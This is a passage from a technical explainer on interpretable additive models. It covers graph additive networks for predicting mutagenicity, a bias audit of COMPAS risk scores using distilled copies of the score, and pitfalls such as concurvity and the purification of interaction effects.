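Bechler-Speicher and colleagues may also have read the labels the wrong way round. In an appendix, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues state that label 1 in this dataset means non-mutagenic. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same coding for a version of the data. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues took the dataset from the same public collection and describe positive values as pointing towards mutagenic, but they don't say how they coded the labels. If they trained on the labels as supplied, a positive score means non-mutagenic. Nitrogen and phosphorus would then slightly raise the risk, while calcium, sodium and lithium would lower it.

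The model that Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues trained on these data somewhat supports this explanation, because it gives a nitrogen atom a contribution of -0.40, which points towards mutagenic under their coding. But it is a different model with its own zero point. Someone with the original GNAN could settle the question quickly by comparing its average scores for known mutagens and for the other molecules.

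The diabetes model is worth checking in the same way. According to Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, it learned that papers on type 1 diabetes seldom mention children, while papers on gestational diabetes often do. This is odd because type 1 is the form best known for starting in childhood. The papers in the dataset may be unusual, or the class names may not match their codes.

### What the highlighted atoms can show

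Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also draw two molecules, with the area of each atom showing its importance. A nitro group stands out in one and a ring of carbon atoms in the other, and they note that both structures are known for their mutagenic effects.

This agreement with chemistry is less reassuring than it looks. An area can't be negative, so a large nitro group could raise or lower the prediction. The model also has no term for rings. It gives every carbon atom the same value, and one counts for more than another only because of its distances to the other atoms, as the middle atom did in hydrogen cyanide. Ring atoms can stand out because they are central or have many neighbours.

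A black-box network can respond to the nitro group more specifically than a GNAN can. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) describes a method that changes a molecule until a network's prediction flips from mutagenic to non-mutagenic. In 93.0% of cases, the change affected the nitro group on the benzene ring. In one example, moving the group from the ring to another part of the molecule flipped the prediction. A GNAN could respond to such a move only through the changed distances, because it cannot represent that the group sits on a ring.

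### Three objections to the design

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that GNANs blur the importance of individual atoms. They measure the importance of atom $i$ by $h_i$, the distance-weighted sum of the values of all atoms in the molecule. An atom with a value of zero therefore scores 0.5 if its neighbour has a value of 1 and the distance weight $\rho$ is 0.5 at one bond. In hydrogen cyanide, hydrogen scores -0.02 on this measure, although its own value contributes -0.29 to the prediction.

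However, the importance formula that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues printed adds up an atom's influence on all the others, as in the last column of the table above, and gives an atom with a value of zero a score of zero. The text around the formula assigns the result to the receiving atom, which may explain the different interpretation. A later paper, *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025), uses the blurred version. The objection therefore applies to one way of computing importance, not to the model's predictions, and users can avoid it by splitting the score by source.

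The second objection is more serious because it concerns what the model can learn. The distances between points don't fully describe a graph. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give two graphs with six points each. One is a triangular prism. The other has two groups of three points, with each point linked to all three in the opposite group. In both graphs, every point has three others at distance one and two at distance two. If all the points are the same type, a GNAN gives both graphs the same score whatever curves it has learned, even though only the prism contains triangles.

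Their third objection is that multiplying $f$ and $\rho$ mixes separate effects together. If $f(x) = 3 + x$ and $\rho(u) = 2 + u$, the product is

$$6 + 2x + 3u + xu$$

This contains a constant, an effect of the input alone, an effect of distance alone, and a joint effect of the two. The two plots show only $f$ and $\rho$, so a reader would have to work out these four parts to see how much the input matters by itself.

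### Replacing distances with small patterns

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a model called AMIGA, which describes an atom's surroundings by counting the small patterns of links it belongs to. They start with all 29 connected patterns of three to five points and keep those that are more common in the training molecules than in 500 randomly rewired versions. For Mutagenicity, this leaves four patterns. The score of a molecule is

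$$\beta_0 + \sum_v \left[F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v)\right]$$

where $x_v$ is the element of atom $v$ and $c_v$ is its set of pattern counts. $F$ gives the effect of the element, $S$ gives the effect of the surrounding structure, and the product of $A$ and $B$ gives their joint effect.

The model centres all four functions, averaging within each molecule first and then across molecules so that large molecules don't dominate. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the split into element, structure and joint effects is then unique. AMIGA also treats the element as a single input with 14 possible values, so a constant can't move between the bars and another term. The signs of $A$ and $B$ can still flip together, but their product stays the same. The split between individual patterns may not be unique.

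Unlike in the pneumonia model, centring here stops the number of atoms that are average in every respect from affecting the prediction. A constant for each atom would add more to a large molecule than to a small one, so it can't be moved into $\beta_0$, which applies once per molecule. AMIGA has no such constant, so an average atom adds nothing to the score.

The paper works through one molecule with three bromine atoms. The element terms contribute -0.70, the structure terms +0.12 and the joint terms -2.25. Adding the constant of 0.67 gives a score of -2.16. Each bromine atom contributes -0.87, mostly from the joint effect of bromine and one pattern. Because label 1 means non-mutagenic, the score corresponds to a probability of about 90% that the molecule is mutagenic. A reader who missed the note about the labels in the appendix would conclude that the molecule is probably non-mutagenic.

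Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues compared the models on five random splits of the Mutagenicity data:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| GNAN | 0.751 |
| AMIGA, element effects only | 0.755 |
| AMIGA, all effects | 0.828 |
| Best black-box graph network | 0.868 |

AMIGA closed about two thirds of the gap between GNAN and the black-box network. It also beat GNAN on seven of the nine other tasks, but its AUC on a protein dataset was clearly lower, at 0.733 against GNAN's 0.821.

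GNAN did no better than the version of AMIGA that uses only element effects, which counts the atoms of each element and adds up fixed scores. The learned distance weighting apparently added nothing useful in this comparison. A plot of $\rho$ would not have shown this, because a smooth decline with distance looks sensible whether or not it helps the model.

The black-box network in the table is a graph isomorphism network. In the original GNAN paper, a network of this type was 69.4% accurate on Mutagenicity, below GNAN's 72.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, which reports AUC, and the two teams trained their models differently. But the black-box network scores higher than GNAN in the table, which casts doubt on the original claim that GNAN matches black-box networks.

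Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether each model's explanations pick out the right points, using two artificial datasets with planted patterns. AMIGA's explanations had AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00 on the two datasets, and GNAN's had 0.71 and 0.45. GNAN's lower scores are not good evidence of blurring, because it had barely learned the tasks. Its average prediction error on the first dataset was 372, compared with 4 for AMIGA. When a model predicts badly, its explanations may pick out the wrong points even if they describe the model perfectly.

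AMIGA still can't represent a nitro group on a benzene ring as one pattern, because the ring has six atoms and AMIGA's patterns have at most five. The patterns also ignore their atoms' elements, so the nitrogen atoms in nitrobenzene and aniline have identical counts and get identical scores. As in GNAN, the difference between the two molecules has to come from oxygen and hydrogen, although AMIGA can at least vary the effect of oxygen with the structure around it.

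### Weightings that no single curve can show

Some extensions of GNAN make its weighting harder to plot. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) uses GNAN to estimate voltages in power grids from incomplete measurements. The ordinary GNAN was less accurate than a black-box network, but its distance curve showed that predictions depended mostly on immediate neighbours. In the extended version, a small neural network takes the properties of the line between two connected points as input, and the model multiplies that network's output by $\rho$. Two pairs of neighbours can then have different weights at the same distance, so a full plot would need an axis for every property of the line.

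*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends GNAN to hypergraphs, in which one link can join any number of points. In its model for classifying points, a neural network learns to compute a separate weight for each pair of neighbours from the points' own features. A feature can therefore affect the prediction through these weights as well as through its shape function, but the curves show only the effect through the shape function. Users can list the weights behind a single prediction but cannot plot the weighting as a whole. The model for classifying links still uses distance curves, one for each level of overlap between links.

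Other designs keep the distance curve but give up some of the shape functions. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* lets a single neural network process several inputs together. The paper justifies this with an outcome that is yes only when exactly one of two inputs is yes. A sum of separate curves can't represent this rule. The scores for "neither" and "both" would have to be below some threshold and the scores for the other two cases above it, yet the two pairs always have the same total. A joint function of the two inputs could represent the rule and still be drawn as a heat map, but GNAN has no interaction terms.

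A group can contain many more than two inputs. *SuperMAN* (2025) describes the same extension and acknowledges that grouped inputs can be interpreted only as a group. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) groups the 768 or 1,536 numbers that represent each piece of text, which mean nothing individually. It keeps a distance curve that can only rise or only fall, so a reader can see how the influence of a piece of text changes with distance, but the function that scores the text has far too many inputs to plot.

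## Criminal risk scores: looking for bias in the curves

COMPAS is a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't inspect it directly as they could the pneumonia, earthquake and molecule models. They can still collect COMPAS scores, train an additive model to reproduce them, and read that model's curves. Researchers used this method to look for racial bias in scores from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014.

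### The score and the 2016 data

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), derives the scores from 137 questions, according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. Some answers come from defendants and the rest come from criminal records. The formula uses education and employment, but not race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counts as medium or high risk.

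*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) is based on scores that ProPublica obtained from Broward County, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. The journalists matched the scores to public criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 matches. Their main dataset covers 6,172 defendants. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and 2,809 defendants (46%) met this definition.

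The score was right about equally often for white and Black defendants (59% and 63%), but its errors differed by race. Among people who weren't rearrested, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

Larson and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to predict who received a medium or high score. After adjusting for sex, age band, prior offences, type of charge and whether the person was later rearrested, being Black added 0.477 to the log-odds, which raises the odds by 61%. Their headline figure, that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, applies to the regression's reference group, where being Black raises the probability of such a score from about 18% to 26%.

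### Two models of the same people

A regression like this gives one number for each input or age band. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared whole curves instead in *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) published a revised version of the method in *Distill-and-Compare*. They trained two tree-based additive models on the 6,172 defendants, using the same six inputs for both, including age, race, sex and number of prior offences. One, the copy, predicts the COMPAS score, and the other, the outcome model, predicts rearrest.

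The researchers then put the two curves for each input side by side. If an input value has height $s$ on the copy's curve and $o$ on the outcome model's curve, the gap and its 95% interval are

$$(s - o) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(o) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, o)}$$

The covariance is there because both models learn from the same people, so an unusual sample can move both curves together. The researchers estimated all three quantities by retraining the models on many splits of the data.

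The interval needs to be for the gap because two curves can differ even where their separate bands overlap. Suppose the heights are 0.5 and 0.2, each with a margin of 0.2. The bands overlap, but if the errors are independent, the gap is 0.3 ± 0.28, which excludes zero. In their 2018 paper, Tan and colleagues nevertheless judge agreement on COMPAS mostly by whether the bands overlap. Each interval also covers only one input value, so a reader who checks 50 ages should expect two or three false alarms even if the models agree. Tan and colleagues describe their intervals as conservative, which would make false alarms less common.

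The size of a gap is harder to trust than its direction, because COMPAS scores are in points and the outcome model's curves are in log-odds. The 2017 paper put them on a common scale by dividing each curve by its own standard deviation. For an input with two values, such as sex, this gives the same two heights, apart from the sign, however large the effect is, so a difference of 0.01 between men and women would look as big as a difference of 1.

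The 2018 paper drops this step and instead transforms any score that isn't already linearly related to the log-odds of the outcome. COMPAS scores already had that linear relationship, so the researchers trained the copy on the raw scores. Comparing the curves still requires a factor for converting points into log-odds, which the paper doesn't give.

### What the curves showed

The copy and the outcome model agreed about prior offences over most of the range. Both models' bands became very wide above 30 priors. The copy put Black defendants at higher risk and white defendants at lower risk than the outcome model did.

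The 2017 paper also reported that COMPAS treated Native Americans as high-risk, although the outcome model put them at relatively low risk. That finding is very weak because the dataset contains only 11 Native Americans, according to a table in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021). In the regression by Larson and colleagues, the 95% interval for Native Americans runs from about -0.11 to 2.90, compared with 0.34 to 0.61 for Black defendants.

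The copy rated women as riskier than their rearrests warranted, and men as less risky than theirs warranted. Only 19% of the defendants were women, but a simpler comparison supports this result. Larson and colleagues estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with high scores.

The two age curves were similar between 20 and 70. Above 70, the 2017 paper found too little evidence to conclude that they differed, while the 2018 paper reported a difference. Only 0.5% of the defendants, or about 31 people, were that old. At 18 and 19, the copy predicted low risk, whereas the outcome model predicted the highest risk for the youngest defendants.

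This apparent leniency towards teenagers may not be a property of COMPAS. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reconstructed the effect of age differently. According to Northpointe's documentation, COMPAS adds up several terms, and only current age and age at first arrest can lower the total. At each age, the lowest score should therefore belong to somebody arrested for the first time, with no other risk factors. Plotting these lowest scores against age should show the effect of age without the other terms.

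Rudin and colleagues worked with the raw score, before Northpointe converts it to the scale from 1 to 10. They found that this score fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from then to age 50, and 0.021 a year after that. On this curve, 18-year-olds get the highest scores. The method assumes that, at most ages, the data include someone with no other risk factors. The researchers could only partly check this assumption.

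The copy's dip at 18 and 19 could come from joint effects that separate curves can't represent. Tan and colleagues found that very young age interacted strongly with sex, type of charge and length of stay. Teenagers may also have scored low on questions the researchers had no data on, in which case the copy would show the effect of those answers as an effect of age.

### Answers the auditors didn't have

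The public data lacked much of the questionnaire. Even after adding probation records, Rudin and colleagues could compute only 15 of the 40 items that make up the main parts of the two recidivism scores. They had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They object to explaining COMPAS with any model, additive or otherwise, that uses so few inputs, because it will attribute the effects of the missing answers to whatever correlates with them.

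COMPAS doesn't use race, so the copy's race curve can't show that it does. In the copy, race most likely stands in for answers that the researchers couldn't see.

Comparing two models gives some protection against this. Suppose that being unemployed adds 0.5 to the log-odds of rearrest, that 60% of Black and 40% of white defendants are unemployed, and that the data don't record employment. The outcome model's race curve will then show a difference of about 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If COMPAS also gives unemployment a weight of 0.5, the copy's race curve will show the same 0.1, and the two will cancel. If COMPAS gives it 0.8, the copy will show 0.16, leaving a gap of 0.06. The gap would mean that COMPAS puts too much weight on something more common among Black defendants. (These numbers are invented.)

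Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs. If COMPAS uses an answer that helps predict rearrest and the data lack it, the copy and the outcome model should both make large errors about the same people. The test measures the correlation between the two models' errors. The researchers applied it to COMPAS and three other scores:

| Score | Correlation between errors (95% interval) |
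|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club's loan ratings | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Chicago police list of people at risk of involvement in a shooting | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Simple weapon-possession score for police stops in New York | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The COMPAS result suggests that important inputs are missing, which fits what Rudin and colleagues found. But the test can't detect an answer that affects the score without predicting rearrest, because leaving it out wouldn't make the outcome model less accurate. Such an answer would be among the hardest to justify using. The errors could also correlate for another reason, such as both models lacking the same joint effect.

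Rudin and colleagues, by contrast, subtracted their estimated age term and found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They attributed ProPublica's result to the assumption that age has a linear effect, but the published regression used three age bands, which are also a crude way to represent a curve. The copy could fit almost any age curve, yet it still put Black defendants at higher risk than the outcome model did. The shape of the age curve is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though missing answers could.

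### How closely does the copy match the score?

Researchers call the match between a copy and the original model fidelity. They commonly measure it by the root mean square error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(S_t - \hat S_t)^2}$$

where $S_t$ is the original score of person $t$, $\hat S_t$ is the copy's prediction and $T$ is the number of people. For COMPAS, this error was about 2.0 points. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so the copy explains only about half of their variation: 1 - (2.0/2.8)² = 0.49.

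The additive form doesn't seem to be the cause, since a random forest did no better (2.02). The amount of data doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people with scores but no known outcomes, the error fell only to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Missing inputs are the most likely explanation.

The method worked much better when the data contained all the inputs. The New York score gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point for each of two other signs, and the copy recovered these weights exactly. Lending Club's ratings were also easier to copy than COMPAS. In the outcome model for its loans, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, than in later years. This effect was much weaker in the copy, perhaps because the company was slow to update its ratings.

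For the Chicago list, the researchers gave the copy 16 inputs, although the police said they used only eight. The copy gave almost no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex. Tan and colleagues argue that a copy's race curve also indicates whether the original model is biased through other inputs, but this doesn't follow if the copy has those inputs too. It can then reproduce the score without using race, so its race curve will be flat however closely the other inputs track race. If the police record more arrests in Black neighbourhoods, for example, the effect will show up in the curves for arrests.

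A copy can also match a model closely when the model is wrong. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a neural network on pneumonia records that gave inputs such as blood oxygen and breathing rate as ranges instead of exact values. They then trained an additive copy of the network using the exact values. The copy's curves had steps at the edges of the ranges, which accurately reflected the network but not patients' risk.

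The researchers therefore measured fidelity to the network and accuracy on the true outcomes separately. For a network trained on the original pneumonia data, the additive copy had an error of 0.35 in reproducing the network's output and an AUC of 0.822 in predicting deaths. A model built from partial dependence plots predicted deaths almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.8215, but it reproduced the network's output less accurately, with an error of 0.47.

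### A race curve learned from rearrests

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) trained additive models made of small neural networks on the Broward County data to predict rearrest, rather than to copy COMPAS. The race curve put Black defendants at higher risk than white or Asian defendants, which the researchers took as a sign that the data may be racially biased.

The curve shows that the model predicts more rearrests for Black defendants when the other inputs are the same, but it doesn't show why. Police may watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, or race may stand in for something missing from the data, such as unemployment. The difference could also reflect a real difference in reoffending, whatever its cause. Whether the pattern appears at all depends partly on the software, since Chang and colleagues found it in some additive models but not in others of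 similar accuracy.

A single race curve can also hide differences between men and women. When Agarwal and colleagues gave their model a separate race curve for each sex, the men's curve looked much like the original, because men make up 81% of the data. The women's curve put Black women at lower risk, and white and Hispanic women at higher risk, than men of the same race. The AUC for women rose from 0.716 to 0.723, but this increase is well within the variation between test runs.

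### Why removing race may not be enough

Agarwal and colleagues suggest keeping race in the model during training and setting its curve to zero afterwards. A model trained without race can still learn the effect of race through correlated inputs, as with asthma in the pneumonia model.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 500 people. The north of the city is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and everyone else lives in the south. In both areas, the rearrest rate is 30% for group A and 50% for group B.

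A model given both race and district learns a race term of 0.85 in log-odds and a flat district curve. A model without race can use only the district. In the north, 200 of the 400 people from group B and 30 of the 100 from group A were rearrested, a rate of 46%. The rate in the south is 34%. The district curve in the model without race therefore differs by 0.50 in log-odds between north and south.

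| Treatment of race | Average prediction, group A | Average prediction, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the model | 30% | 50% |
| Left out of training | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| Term set to zero after training | 39.6% | 39.6% |

Leaving race out preserves more than a third of the difference between the groups. The model without race also predicts a 46% risk for members of group A in the north, whose actual rate is 30%. A reader would see no race curve, and the district curve would look like an ordinary neighbourhood effect.

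Setting the term to zero works perfectly in this example only because the district has no effect of its own. In real data, other inputs can differ between groups and also predict rearrest, so their curves will still produce different average scores. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age, with no race term to delete, was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. This is presumably because the Black defendants in the data were younger on average.

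Prediction accuracy won't reveal the problem either. When Chang and colleagues left race out of an EBM trained on these data, its average prediction loss rose by only 0.1%. Either race added little predictive information, or the other inputs supplied most of the same information.

### When the arrests are biased

The outcome model predicts new arrests, which record only the offences that police detected and acted on. Suppose that 40% of people in each group reoffend, but police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in group B and half of those in group A. The rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%, and the outcome model's race curve shows a difference of 0.54 in log-odds.

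A risk score that predicts these arrests correctly will have the same difference between the groups, so the two race curves will match and the audit will find no bias. A fairer score that gave both groups the same risk would fail the audit, because its copy would have a flat race curve while the outcome model's curve would differ by 0.54 between the groups. The fairer score would therefore appear to favour group B.

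Tan and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination may have affected the arrest data. If rearrests overstate how often Black defendants in Broward County reoffended relative to white defendants, the gap between the race curves understates how much COMPAS overrated Black defendants' risk. Checking this would require evidence about offences that didn't lead to an arrest, for example from anonymous surveys.

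## Equally accurate models that draw different curves

Equally accurate additive models of the Broward County records show different effects for race. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, race had a strong effect on predicted rearrest in a model built from splines and almost none in a variant of the EBM. Their AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745, and each varied by about 0.015 between runs, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either plot. For length of stay, the spline model showed risk rising steeply, while another method's curve was flat.

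A reviewer therefore has to ask whether a curve's shape comes from the data or from the method that fitted it, even when the shape doesn't look odd.

### Nine methods on ten datasets

Chang and colleagues compared nine methods on ten datasets of 457 to 284,807 records each, including the pneumonia data. Two of the methods were EBMs, and two used XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, restricted to trees with a single split so that no tree could combine inputs. One used splines. Another, the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), learns a height for each value of an input and penalises differences between neighbouring heights, which produces flat stretches separated by jumps. The other three were versions of logistic regression.

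The six flexible methods had almost the same average AUC, between 0.862 and 0.866. These scores are little help in judging which method's curves are right, because nobody knows the true curves for real patients or defendants.

The researchers therefore made 30 datasets with known curves. They fitted a model to each of six of the original datasets with each of five methods, then kept the real inputs and generated new labels using the model's curves as the truth. A method tended to recover the true curves best when the same method had produced them. For example, splines did well on labels generated from spline curves and badly on those from FLAM curves, and FLAM did the reverse.

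The table compares accuracy on the real data with the match to the true curves. On each dataset, the method closest to the true curves gets a match score of 100 and the furthest gets 0. The last column shows each method's lowest match score over the five sources of truth, averaged over the six datasets.

| Method | Average AUC, real data | Worst-case match to true curves |
|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 0.864 | 53.8 |
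| XGBoost, single splits | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| EBM, best-first variant | 0.862 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20.3 |

Models whose AUCs differ by 0.001 can differ greatly in how well their curves match the true ones. Splines were the most misleading, because they ranked much better on accuracy than on matching the true curves.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall. Their final ranking adds up six criteria, one of which rewards a method for drawing sharp dips in real data, though it's uncertain whether those dips are genuine. On the simulated data alone, the EBM was only slightly ahead of splines in the worst case. Caruana, who co-wrote the comparison, also helped develop EBMs.

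### Models that use few inputs

The two kinds of EBM differ only in the order in which they add trees. The ordinary one cycles through all the inputs, so inputs that carry similar information each get part of the effect. The best-first variant picks the input that reduces the error most at each step. If prior offences and age already provide most of the predictive information that race would add, this variant's race curve stays nearly flat, although the model may still treat racial groups differently through the other curves.

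To measure how many inputs each model depends on, Chang and colleagues removed every term except the constant, then added the terms back one at a time, starting with the most useful. A model that recovers its accuracy after two or three terms depends on few inputs. The best-first EBM recovered its accuracy faster than the ordinary EBM on all ten datasets.

Chang and colleagues suggest that anyone looking for bias should use models that spread effects over many inputs, although people often prefer models with few inputs because there is less to read.

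They also found that models with few inputs can predict worse for small groups. On census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, switching from the ordinary to the best-first EBM raised the average prediction loss by 5.3%. The loss rose most for the two smallest groups, by 19% for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other" and by 7.1% for the 311 Native Americans. The increase was about the same for the 3,124 Black people (5.4%) as for white people (5.2%).

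The evidence from Broward County is weaker because the groups are small. The loss rose by 6.5% for the 31 Asian defendants and fell by 2.3% for the 11 Native Americans. The census data provide stronger evidence about women. When the researchers removed sex from the ordinary EBM, the loss rose by 5.8% for the 10,771 women and by 1.5% for the men.

### Smooth curves miss jumps, and trees invent them

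Suppose an input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. The best-fitting straight line, which is the smoothest possible curve, rises steadily from -0.25 to 1.25, so a reader would see a gradual effect and miss the threshold. If the outcome instead rises steadily from 0 to 1, the best tree with a single split predicts 0.25 below the midpoint and 0.75 above it, so its plot shows a threshold that doesn't exist.

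Practical methods are much more flexible than this, but they still have the same tendency. A spline with more pieces can bend more sharply, and an EBM sums thousands of small trees, which usually breaks one large step into many small ones. But where records are sparse, a tree has few places to split, so a large step can remain.

Smoothing can make a curve look more believable but wrong for more patients, as happened with the P/F ratio in the comparison by Chang and colleagues. The EBM and FLAM curves both showed the sharp dip where analysts had filled in missing values with the average. The spline couldn't drop that sharply, so it bent downwards over the whole range from about 300 to 600 and understated the risk of patients whose true ratio was in that range.

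Blood pressure is an example of the opposite error. In the real intensive-care data, the EBM's curve for systolic pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors starting more aggressive treatment at those values. But the EBM and XGBoost also drew a drop at 175 and a jump at 225 in a simulated version of the data. Treatment thresholds can't have caused those, because the simulated labels came from a smooth curve. The trees may therefore have partly caused the dips at 175 and 225 in the real data, perhaps because few patients have such high pressures.

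Researchers also disagree about which methods smooth too much. Van Ness and colleagues found that neural networks do, but write that spline models don't. Chang and colleagues limited their splines to 50 knots, the points where the pieces join, because using more made fitting unworkable on the larger datasets. More knots might have helped the splines follow the jumps. The model by Van Ness and colleagues has a setting that controls how much neighbouring bins influence each other, so the analyst partly chooses how jagged the curves look.

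A reviewer who suspects that a curve's shape comes from the fitting method can fit the same records with a different kind of curve. If a jump appears with trees but not with splines, this doesn't show which is right, so the reviewer has to look at the raw outcomes and the number of records on either side of the jump.

### Inputs that can replace each other

Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every record, and the outcome is equal to both of them. Each of these models then predicts perfectly:

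$$2x_1 - x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The plot for $x_2$ slopes downwards in one model and upwards in the other. A doctor who knows that $x_2$ is harmful would reject $2x_1 - x_2$ as scientifically wrong and accept the other model, even though both give the same prediction for every record.

Statisticians call this condition concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define the perfect form as the existence of functions $g_i$ and a constant $c_0$, not all zero, such that

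$$c_0 + \sum_i g_i(x_i) = 0$$

for every record. Anyone can add such a combination to a fitted model without changing its predictions on the data. In the example, the combination is $x_1 - x_2$, and adding 1.5 times this to $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ gives $2x_1 - x_2$.

Equally accurate models can draw different curves even when their inputs are uncorrelated. Siems and colleagues give the example of an input $z$ that follows a bell curve around zero and a second input equal to $|z|$. Their correlation is zero because $|z|$ is high at both ends of $z$'s range. An additive model can still turn $z$ into $|z|$ with a V-shaped curve, so it can predict an outcome of $|z|$ from either input. A neural additive model trained on that outcome used both, and its two learned contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

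In real data, two inputs are rarely interchangeable in every record. Two blood tests or two neighbourhood statistics may rise and fall together in most records, and the few records in which they differ then determine how the model divides the effect between them, so a handful of unusual patients can change the slope of both curves.

The models' predictions can also differ if the relation between the inputs changes after deployment. For a new patient with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the model $2x_1 - x_2$ predicts 5 and the other predicts 2. Testing on held-out data from the original hospital would not reveal this difference, because the two inputs are always equal there.

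Siems and colleagues propose a penalty that discourages overlapping curves during training. For a model with $p$ inputs, it's the average strength of the correlation between pairs of contributions:

$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),\, f_j(x_j)\big)\right|$$

Training then minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda R$, where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the curves' contributions uncorrelated. In the V-shaped example, the penalty reduced their correlation from 0.92 to about zero with little loss of accuracy.

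The penalty makes some plots much easier to read. In one test, a model of a time series had a daily curve and a weekly curve, both flexible enough to contain rapid waves. Without the penalty, the two curves contained large waves that cancelled each other out, and neither looked like a daily or weekly pattern. The penalty removed these waves, and the predictions stayed about as accurate.

When two inputs are identical, however, the penalty makes the model use only one of them. Siems and colleagues repeated this test from 40 random starting points and found that neither input was favoured. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and only $x_1$ affected the outcome, the penalised model was more likely to use $x_1$, but the result still depended partly on the starting point.

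Siems and colleagues argue that, of two models with similar accuracy, the one with less concurvity is generally preferable. Following this advice can mislead an auditor. If district closely tracks race, a model penalised for concurvity may put the whole effect on district and leave the race curve flat, much like the best-first EBM. Training from several starting points would at least show that the choice of district over race was arbitrary.

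### Effects that move between curves and heat maps

Heat maps create another ambiguity, even when the inputs are unrelated. Suppose the score should be 1 for patients with both of two conditions and 0 for everyone else, and that all four combinations are equally common. A model can put this rule entirely in the heat map and leave both curves flat. It can also start from a constant of 0.25, add 0.25 for each condition that is present and subtract 0.25 for each that is absent. The heat map then adds 0.25 if the patient has both conditions or neither, and subtracts 0.25 otherwise.

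The two versions always make the same predictions, but the flat curves suggest that neither condition matters on its own, while the other version suggests that each is harmful by itself. Centring the curves doesn't determine which interpretation is right.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a rule that they call purification: a heat map may contain only what the curves can't express. This means that every row and every column of the map must average zero, with each cell weighted by how common that combination of inputs is. The procedure has four steps:

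1. Take the average of each row, subtract it from the cells in that row, and add it to the curve of the row's input at that value.
2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat both steps until all the averages are zero, because correcting the columns can disturb the rows.
4. Centre the curves by moving their averages into the constant.

None of these steps changes a prediction. For the two conditions, they turn the version with flat curves into the one with the constant of 0.25.

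The result depends on how common each combination is. Take a model that predicts $y = x_1 x_2$, where both inputs are either -1 or +1, unrelated to each other, and $x_1$ is +1 half the time. If $x_2$ is also balanced, raising $x_1$ increases the prediction for half the people and decreases it for the other half. The average effect is zero, so the purified curve for $x_1$ is flat and the heat map contains everything. If $x_2$ is +1 for 80% of people, its average is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6, and the purified curve for $x_1$ is $0.6x_1$:

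| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of records | Prediction | Curve for $x_1$ | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | +1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| +1 | -1 | 10% | -1 | +0.6 | -1.6 |
| -1 | +1 | 40% | -1 | -0.6 | -0.4 |
| -1 | -1 | 10% | +1 | -0.6 | +1.6 |

In a hospital where 80% of patients have $x_2 = -1$, the same model would have the curve $-0.6x_1$. Two teams could both purify the model correctly, yet one would report that $x_1$ raises the risk and the other that it lowers it.

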